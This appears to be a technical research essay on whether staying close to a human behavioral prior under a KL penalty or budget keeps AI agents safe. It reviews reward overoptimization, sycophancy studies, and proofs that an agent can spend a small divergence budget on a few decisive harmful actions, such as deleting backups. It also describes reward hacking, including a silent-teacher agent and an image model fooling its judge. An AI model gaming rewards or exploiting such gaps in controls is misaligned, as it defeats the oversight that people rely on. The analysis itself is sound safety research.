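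The defenders' second reply is therefore correct in this setting. But retraining works by changing the prior. After enough rounds, the prior mostly describes what the system produced while pursuing its objective, so staying close to it no longer means staying close to the original data.

### What a guided sampler actually samples

Guided images generally don't show what a tilted distribution looks like at a high weight, although the argument from images assumes they do. Tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting. At each step the image is still partly noise, so the sampler needs the score of the tilted distribution with that much noise added. Ordinary guidance instead adds noise to the prior and to the labelled distribution separately, then combines their scores. The two procedures agree only when no noise is left. The exact guidance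 that Lu and colleagues derived for offline reinforcement learning corrects this mismatch.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solve a small case exactly. The label is a number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and each sample equals its label plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The prior over samples therefore has a variance of 2, and samples with the label 0 have a variance of 1. They compare two standard samplers, one that adds fresh noise at every step and one that doesn't. Without guidance, both produce the same distribution. With guidance toward the label 0, their formulas give these variances:

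| Guidance weight | Tilted distribution | Sampler with fresh noise | Sampler without fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

At a weight of 10, the second sampler's output has about a ninetieth of the variance it should have, so the loss of variety in guided images comes partly from the sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, in the limit of very small steps, the sampler with fresh noise alternates between removing noise as if there were no extra guidance and moving the sample toward a sharpened distribution with a weight of 2w − 1.

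*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) considers an even simpler case, in which two classes occupy separate intervals on a line. Every point in the chosen class has probability 1 of belonging to it, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the formula gives the same tilted distribution at every positive weight. Yet as the weight increases, the guided samples concentrate toward the edge of the chosen class that is farthest from the other class.

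The cause is again the noisy stage. While noise blurs the two classes together, the classifier is most confident about points far from the other class, so guidance pushes samples away from that class. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the results as drifting toward "archetypes". The guidance weight probably affected the robot policies of Frans and colleagues for the same reason. Guiding a planner toward "good" plans could similarly push it toward the plans least like bad ones, even if the judge doesn't score those plans higher.

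This example also shows that, in theory, classifier guidance stays fairly close to the prior. A classifier's score has a ceiling because a probability cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 equally common and clearly separate classes, the tilted distribution is the prior restricted to one class, so it is never more than log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the prior, however high the weight. A value model's score need not have a ceiling, so if the model scores a strange plan high enough, a higher weight can move the agent much further from the prior.

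Strong guidance is also sensitive to small errors in the network. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a guided sample can swing past the edge of the data and then return. Few training examples lie out there, so the network's errors in that region barely affect its average error. For any average error above zero, they construct a case in which a high enough guidance weight almost always leaves the final sample outside the data. They suggest choosing the highest weight at which samples do not swing out and back.

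### Exaggerated features and a partial collapse

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, observe that image models produce much worse pictures without a label than with one, so they treat the general model as a crude summary of the data. In their one-dimensional example, the general model is a single bell curve centered on 0 with variance 1. The labelled model has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with variance 1.

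The guided distribution has an exact formula, which combines two effects. First, guidance multiplies the positions of the peaks and their variance by the weight w. At w = 10, this would put the peaks at −30 and 30, each with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Second, the sampler starts from noise with a variance of 1, but it would need a variance of 10 to produce that full distribution, so it reaches mainly the inner side of each peak.

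By the formula, half of the positive samples at w = 10 fall between about 25.6 and 28.2, compared with about 2.3 and 3.7 without extra guidance. The samples at w = 10 are far more extreme than anything in the labelled data and about 27 standard deviations from the middle of the prior, yet they lean toward the center. The tilted distribution would be no closer to the prior, since its peaks are at −30 and 30. Its divergence from the prior is about 450 nats, compared with about 4 at w = 1.

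No real classifier could push samples this hard, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Guidance can because the general model leaves out most of the class it should contain. The ratio of the class model's density to the general model's therefore grows without limit as a sample moves outward, and guidance raises that ratio to a power. A behavioral prior that poorly represents the situations where an agent works could cause the same problem.

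In more dimensions, the samples lean toward the picture the guided model would produce starting from zero noise. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this collapse has a limit, so some variety survives at any weight. They tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, drawing 512 samples at each weight from prompts that normally give an even split between two kinds of picture, such as a subject facing left or right. As the weight rose, more pictures matched the kind made from nearly zero noise, but the other kind did not disappear.

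Their theory assumes that the two models have the same spread around each peak, which they call unrealistic, and that the network has learned both without error. They also expect guidance to help less as unlabelled generation improves. If they are right, guidance succeeds partly by steering away from the defects of a weak general model, which is different from pursuing a goal under the restraint of a good prior.

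### When the score rises and the result gets worse

The best-known measurements of overoptimization, in which a system's score rises while what the score is meant to measure gets worse, come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people to label pairs of texts, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the scores from both reward models as the language model's text moved away from its original distribution. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose at first and then fell.

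Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When the system simply picked the best of n texts, the large model's score fitted the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d · (a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better results. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

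These curves support the defenders' first reply, since a moderate distance from the prior gave the best results. They also support the critics, because the prior limited how far the text moved but did not make the proxy more accurate. The experiments are four years old, and both judges were neural networks.

Image models have the same problem when engineers fine-tune them to earn a high score. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded an image model for drawing the requested number of animals, with a vision-language model as the judge. The image model learned to fool the judge by adding writing that resembled the number.

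Guidance can lower realism even when the image prior stays fixed. Guo and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion 1.5, without fine-tuning it, toward a made-up reward from an image classifier with a random final layer. The reward rose and then leveled off, at a higher value when guidance was stronger. Meanwhile, the pictures changed from realistic scenes with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylized ones.

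### Many agents no longer train with a penalty

A guided image generator uses its prior at every sampling step. In language-model training, by contrast, the original model affects the result through the starting weights and any KL penalty, and many developers have now dropped the penalty.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on language model post-training, traces how the use of the KL penalty changed. The first project to apply this kind of reinforcement learning to language models set a target for the KL divergence. A controller raised the penalty's weight, β, when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when the divergence was below it, by at most 2% per update. Developers later moved to a small fixed β. Many recipes for reasoning models, which train on problems such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer, have no penalty at all.

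The trend has continued with agents that use tools. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also helped develop TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. When the TMax team tested a small penalty, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

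Developers still limit how training changes these models, but they now do so by discarding updates where the model has moved too far from the copy that generated its recent attempts. This helps keep training stable, but because the copy also changes as training proceeds, it does not limit the model's total distance from human text.

The formula at the center of the analogy does not describe the training objective of these systems. With β at zero, there is no tilted distribution to aim for, and the prior matters mainly as a starting point. That starting point can still have a strong influence, because a model that learns from its own attempts can be rewarded only for something it has produced. Lambert cites evidence that such training tends to find solutions close to the original model. In one experiment, the divergence on a new task explained 96% of the variation in how much models forgot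 of their earlier abilities. However, a strong enough reward can overcome the tendency to stay close to the original model.

Lambert says developers dropped the penalty when training on rewards from a checking program because these rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than those from learned reward models. An agent that pursues learned human values would not have that advantage.

### Whether training goes beyond the original model

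If a human prior confines a system to human results, training should only make the system better at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues seemed to show this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first try, but with enough attempts the original models solved more overall. Training made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

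*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result by training for longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model got wrong on every attempt. ProRL kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model. Like the retraining that Guo and colleagues studied, this allowed the model to move far from where it began while staying close to its current prior.

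The original model may be able to succeed even if it fails every attempt in a test. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a model trained on human writing gives each correct step a probability of one half. None of the steps is unusual, but the chance of producing the whole proof is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in a million trillion trillion. Making the proof certain requires a KL divergence of about 69 nats from the original model. A system can therefore use steps that any mathematician would recognize to reach a result that no person has found.

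By late 2026, AI had produced such results. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic (October 2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reported that one of its internal models had found the central algorithm without human input. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample, also found by an internal model, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem for operators on Hilbert spaces. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) in *Has an artificial intelligence solved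 the invariant subspace problem?*

These results refute the strongest form of the typicality objection, because they show that systems that begin by learning from human writing can go beyond what people have done, at least in mathematics. But the results also weaken the case for relying on the prior for safety. If ordinary steps can lead to a proof that no person had found, a planner can also cause an unprecedented harm through a series of ordinary actions. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof however unusual it is, but a planner has only its value model to judge where its actions lead.

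## A behavioral prior records what people do, not what they endorse

Some ordinary actions are bad in themselves. People flatter their managers, put off their tax returns, lie about why they are late and make mistakes in arithmetic. An accurate behavioral prior gives each of these acts a probability that matches how often it appears in the record. Endorsement, the approval a person would give on informed reflection, does not affect that probability.

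Image priors mostly avoid this problem because features that are common in photographs are nearly always realistic. A model trained on photographs gives a high probability to faces with two eyes and to shadows that fall the right way. Users want that realism from the prior and specify the rest in the prompt. Designers rely on a behavioral prior to keep an agent's conduct acceptable, but how often people do something is a much weaker guide to whether it is acceptable.

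Image priors also reproduce stereotypes, so the contrast is only partial. If most photographs of company directors show men, a generator will mostly draw men when a user asks for a director. Each picture is realistic, but many people object to the overall pattern. Developers can correct it by adding missing subjects to the training data or by fine-tuning on a curated collection. The prior then partly reflects the developers' choices.

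### The cost of a common vice

Suppose a manager presents a weak plan and asks an employee for an opinion. In the record, 60% of employees praise the plan and 1% point out its main flaw, while the rest say something noncommittal. On reflection, nearly all of them would endorse pointing out the flaw. For an agent with this prior,

t(candid) / t(flattering) = (0.01 / 0.60) · exp[ (V(candid) − V(flattering)) / β ]

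The value model must score the candid reply higher by β · ln 60, or about 4.1β, just to make the two replies equally likely. Making the candid reply ten times as likely takes a gap of about 6.4β. An ordinary image prior already gives a well-formed face a higher probability than a deformed one, so the classifier needs to shift the odds much less.

An agent that never flatters but otherwise follows the prior diverges from it by only 0.92 nats, but it points out the flaw just 2.5% of the time because most of its replies are noncommittal. Pointing out the flaw every time requires a divergence of 4.6 nats. A low β makes this worthwhile if the value model scores candor correctly.

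### Inferring values from behavior

People's behavior is also the largest source of evidence about what they value. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer goals from actions. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise. The inferred value of an action with probability p is then τ · log p, plus a constant. In the example, flattery's inferred value is 4.1τ higher than candor's because flattery is 60 times as common.

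Using these inferred values to steer the agent makes the problem worse. Substituting τ · log p for V in the tilted distribution gives

t(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + τ/β)

If τ equals β, guidance raises the odds of flattery over candor from 60:1 to 3,600:1, because the value model has learned the tendency toward flattery already in the prior.

A designer could instead allow for human error, but then has to decide which actions are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is not enough to decide this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce the observed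 behavior.

For example, someone who wins most games of chess may be a good player who wants to win. The same moves also fit someone who wants to lose but is always wrong about how. Watching more games would not show which is true, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior does not reliably reveal their values either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that people want nothing and act by reflex, and another is that they want exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Even if an observer finds a sensible explanation, reversing both the goals and the planner, which turns goals into actions, gives an explanation of about the same length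 with the opposite values. The argument assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages.

People nevertheless infer one another's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. A designer can build such assumptions into a value model, but cannot obtain them from behavior alone. People can also dispute which assumptions to use, because judgments about rationality differ between cultures and sometimes change when the same person thinks again.

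### When people consume more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies the mistake of inferring what people want from what they do. In its example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

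Their model applies this to an online feed. A reflective self gains an average benefit b from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The time spent on an item is worth 1 elsewhere. An impulsive self takes the next item with probability c, whether or not the reflective self wants it. If the person visits at all, the expected session length and net benefit are

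length = 1/(1 − q) + c/(1 − c)

benefit = (b − 1)/(1 − q) − c/(1 − c)

With b = 1.5, the formulas give:

| Feed | q | c | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | about 0.87 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | about 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

Both changes make sessions 50% longer, but one raises the benefit by half and the other eliminates it. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart, even if it wants to help its users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the compulsive pull can change, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit, because any stronger pull would make the reflective self stay away. If more compulsive items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together before they diverge.

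*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behavior with stated preferences on Twitter. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting and lingering. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

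Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and they rated the political tweets from that ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Yet Twitter's tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

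The small positive result for all tweets shows that behavior carries some information about what people want, but for political tweets, behavior was misleading. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only two weeks.

Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, which reduced anger and partisanship. But partisanship fell mainly because the new ranking included fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility toward political opponents stayed about the same. A quick survey answer may still differ from what a person would endorse on informed reflection.

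### Flattery in the prior and in the ratings

With language models, we can look for the same gap in both parts of the formula. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants. They also found that human raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views, and suggested that such ratings partly caused the sycophancy.

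According to more recent evidence, much of the cause lies earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two opinions the model supports. Before any fine-tuning, when the models had only learned to continue text, they sided with the user 71–72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. After training on example conversations, they did so 80–92% of the time.

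Later training on preferences between replies raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues caution that larger models wrote many of the example conversations. Those models had already learned from human preferences, so those preferences may have had an indirect effect.

The models did more than copy how people give advice, though. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared human and AI replies to 3,027 personal questions. People offered emotional validation in 22% of replies, while eight AI models did so in 76%. People accepted the user's framing of the problem 60% of the time, and the models 90%. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) warns that these gaps may partly reflect other differences between models and people, such as in moral judgment. Still, the comparisons suggest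 that a prior built from human advice would flatter less than the assistants did.

Ratings can also reward flattery directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality. Because they gave these ratings soon after the conversation, the ratings measure approval in the moment, and a value model trained on them would learn to score flattery highly.

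But raters do not always prefer flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

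A value model can also inherit the prior's preference for whatever is common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favor replies that the original model finds likely, even when the replies are equally correct. Suppose the learned score is the correct value plus α · log p(x). The tilted distribution becomes

t(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(V(x)/β)

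where V is now the correct value. Candor then needs a lead of (β + α) · ln 60 to match flattery. If α equals β, this is 8.2β, twice as much as before. More ratings of the same kind would not remove the bias, because they would only estimate the raters' preferences more precisely.

### Human text also records norms

Defenders of the analogy can reply that human writing records how people judge conduct as well as what they do, in laws, apologies, advice columns and expressions of regret. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, for instance, people describe their own conduct and strangers vote on whether they were wrong. A model trained on such text can learn both that people often flatter their managers and that many people disapprove of it.

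This answers part of the objection. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to statements of regret, because those statements are also behavior, but it is reasonable to assume that people often mean what they say. A designer who assumes this can use the text to train a better value model or select better examples.

Text that records norms does not automatically improve the prior over actions. If people often condemn lying and also often lie, an accurate prior will reproduce both, and the two can appear in the same conversation. Recorded norms also conflict, and a forum's verdicts reflect the views of the people who vote there. Cheng, Lee and colleagues say that their human responses, which came from Reddit and professional columnists, probably reflect prevailing American norms.

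### Replacing the raw prior with a chosen character

A second reply is that developers don't have to deploy the raw prior. They can train a model to act like a particular character, such as an honest and careful assistant, and use that model as the prior instead. Suppose that in the earlier example this character praises the weak plan 5% of the time and points out the flaw 50% of the time. Pointing out the flaw is now 10 times as likely as praise under the prior, so the value model no longer has to overcome a bias toward praise.

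It is uncertain how completely such training replaces the original behavior. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two language models on the other's instruction data as well as its own. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question changes the answer. The pattern of biases depended more on the original model than on the instruction data. These were fairly small, older models, and the instruction data were not designed to remove biases.

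Later training can reduce one form of sycophancy while strengthening another. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues tested, the final models were less likely than the originals to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. For SmolLM3, the rate fell from 66% to 43%. But the final models agreed with users' opinions more often than the originals did, in 92–94% of cases.

When this training works, it supports a modified version of the analogy. The agent stays close to a good character because developers decided what such a character would do and trained the model to do it. The protection depends on that decision rather than on similarity to ordinary human behavior, much as a curated image prior depends on someone's choice of pictures.

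### Rare atrocities stay rare

The defenders' best reply is that acts as rare as mass murder stay rare, just as an accurate imitator of people would be very unlikely to seize total control. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula that shows how much rarity matters. If p is the prior probability of some kind of behavior, tilting changes it by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(V/β) when the behavior occurs, m₀ is the average when it does not, and Z is the overall average. The factor p · (1 − p) is small for behavior that is very rare or nearly universal. Suppose the value model mistakenly scores one act above all the alternatives, which have equal scores. At β = 1, its new probability is:

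| Prior probability | Score 1 point too high | Score 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.13 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | about 150 in a billion |

The same error that makes a common vice almost certain leaves a one-in-a-billion act very unlikely. Only an error of about 20 points would make the rare act likely, so the prior is an advantage over having none.

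The prior's protection weakens if the value model's scores have no upper limit, and it also depends on the situation. Few people forge documents, but forgery may be common among people who are hiding a theft. An agent in a similar position will have a prior based on what those people do. The prior also suppresses rare good acts, such as reporting a powerful employer's crimes at great personal sacrifice.

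### Whose behavior, and in what role

A designer therefore has to decide whose behavior the prior should describe. Recordings of the general population include its vices. A prior built from recordings of nurses on duty, for example, would give more weight to checking a dose than one built from recordings of the same people at home, because the job comes with training, rules and supervision. Choosing whom to record, and in what role, can reduce how much the value model has to correct.

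Preference data show how much people's role can affect their choices. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to study diverse values.

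These averages include many cases in which agreement was appropriate. The differences were larger when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the raters' role cannot explain the whole difference. But a designer who asks only for "human preferences" could get either result.

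The effective prior also changes with the information an agent receives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An adviser that is generally frank may become more deferential after it learns who is asking.

Narrowing the prior to one admirable person removes many vices but can leave the agent doing little except imitating that person. A very accurate model may predict that the person will almost certainly take one particular action. If the prior gives that action a probability of 0.999 and a better one 0.0001, the value model must score the better action 9.2β higher to make the two equally likely.

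A designer can restore some variety by predicting what the person would do under slightly different conditions, such as seeing the options in a different order or having just thought of something else. This works best when the person overlooked an option by chance, rather than rejecting it for a good reason. The designer must still pick the right person, and the model must imitate them accurately, since even small errors can matter when an agent is free to exploit them.

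## A limit on total divergence can be spent on a few decisive actions

Even if designers choose the right people to imitate, the behavioral prior restrains the agent only through a penalty or a cap on KL divergence. The penalty is β per nat, and the cap, called a KL budget, applies to the total divergence over an episode. In both cases, the agent decides where in the episode to diverge. An AI office assistant could write thousands of ordinary words and use nearly all its divergence on the line that authorizes a payment.

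### How the total adds up

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let hₜ stand for everything written before token xₜ. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁|h₁) · p(x₂|h₂) · … · p(xₙ|hₙ)

The agent's distribution q factors in the same way. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

log[q(x)/p(x)] = Σ log[q(xₜ|hₜ) / p(xₜ|hₜ)]

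Now average both sides over the texts that the agent writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence for the episode. On the right, each term becomes the per-token KL, the divergence at a single step:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ Σ KL(q(·|hₜ) ‖ p(·|hₜ)) ]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence: the total over an episode is the expected sum of the per-token KL.

Suppose an episode has 10,000 tokens, one of which starts an irreversible action. The prior gives that token a one-in-a-million chance. If the agent always chooses it and follows the prior everywhere else, the total divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The average is 0.0014 nats per token, which looks like almost perfect agreement with the prior. If the agent chooses the token only half the time, the total divergence is about 6.2 nats.

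A limit on average divergence is therefore much looser than it looks. An average of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats over the same 10,000-token episode, enough to make seven separate one-in-a-million choices certain. A penalty of β per nat has a similar weakness. The agent gains by making a one-in-a-million choice certain whenever doing so raises the expected value by more than 13.8β, whether the episode has ten tokens or 10,000.

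### What a KL budget guarantees

A budget does limit how likely any event can become. Let p be the event's probability under the prior, a its probability under the agent, and B the budget. Sorting all possible texts into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it doesn't, can only lower the measured divergence. Therefore

a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] ≤ B

A simpler but slightly looser bound follows:

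a ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

With a divergence limit of 10 nats, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of about 76% by the first formula and 77% by the second. The table shows the smallest divergence that raises a rare event to a given probability.

| Probability under the prior | Raised to 1% | Raised to 50% | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
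| 1 in a million | 0.08 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 nats | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

Making a very rare act certain takes a large divergence from the prior, but making it happen once in a hundred episodes takes almost none, and that is still far too often if the act is disastrous.

Under any finite limit on KL divergence, events that the prior gives zero probability stay impossible. By contrast, a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, lets an agent move 1% of its probability to an act that the prior never takes. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares the two measures and proves that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those the value model scores highest, even if the prior is a perfect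 copy of people the designers trust.

In practice, few acts have zero probability, because a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability. Designers can still make an act impossible, for instance by withholding access to the payment system. The protection then comes from that restriction rather than from what the model learned about human behavior.

### Pixels and decisive tokens

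Images rarely depend on such small changes. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and changing any one of them leaves the picture essentially the same to a viewer. People judge the picture as a whole, so guidance usually has to change many pixels to make an image much better or worse. In text, however, one wrong digit in an account number can send money to the wrong person, and a missing "not" can reverse a medical instruction.

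Image sampling also has decisive moments. The early denoising steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, largely fix its layout, and later steps mostly fill in detail, so a small push at the start can change what the finished picture shows. But a person can look at the picture and discard it before anyone uses it, while an agent's early action may already have had its effect.

### Why an imitator leaves room for bad actions

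Designers trust certain people, but they measure the agent's divergence from a model that imitates those people. Cohen and colleagues call the people's behavior the trusted policy and the model the base policy. Training keeps the trusted policy close to the base policy, and a KL budget keeps the agent close to the base policy too. The agent can still be far from the trusted policy, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two points near a third are fairly near each other.

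Suppose the trusted people never delete their company's backups, but the model gives deletion a 1 in 1,000 chance. The people's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats. An agent identical to the model has no divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes deletes the backups and they never do. If the limit on divergence from the model is 6.9 nats, an agent can delete the backups every time.

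More training could lower the model's 1-in-1,000 estimate. But in a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful imitator has too little evidence to rule out actions people would never take, so it must give them some probability. Cohen and colleagues study this problem in an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of every computer program that might describe how people choose their actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ in that average, so short programs count for more. Programs lose weight when they predict the data badly.

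Suppose one program describes the trusted people well. A second program behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then searches for the actions that the value model scores highest and takes them. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. If the second program is the first plus Δ bits of added instructions, it keeps 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

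When the event does happen, the imitator must therefore give the high-scoring behavior at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its prediction. An agent that switches to that behavior adds at most Δ · ln 2 nats of divergence from the imitator. For twenty extra bits, that is at most 13.9 nats, about the same divergence as making a one-in-a-million event certain.

The main theorem is that for any value model, any event that has not happened before, and any target below the highest achievable value, some policy exceeds the target while keeping its KL divergence under a limit. The limit depends on the length of the shortest programs that specify the value model, the event and the target, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. It doesn't depend on how the trusted people would behave after the event.

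The amount of training data also has little effect. As the record grows, the simplest event that has never happened takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can exist within a small divergence limit, but not that training will find it. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and neural networks resemble it only loosely. Cohen and colleagues consider the fixed amount of code small, but 1,000 bits would already allow a divergence of up to 693 nats, far more than the limits in their own experiment. The result is most worrying for long tasks, because a limit that grows with the number of steps will eventually exceed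 the one-time divergence from switching, however large.

### The silent teacher

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the prior. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's replies. A separate classifier scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

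They first tried a fixed penalty per nat, but it was hard to tune. Either the rewards outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They then built the agent so that it could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode, which averages 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many of them fit into 256 tokens. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several blank lines, the original model also gave more blank lines a high probability, so further silence added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more replies, which added to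 the divergence only once.

With 10 nats, the agent could not afford the new spacing or make every reply empty. It still used nearly all its budget to move toward silence and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
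| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer without changing the budget, which lowered the average per-token KL. Even so, the share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. They advise developers to track total divergence rather than the per-token average.

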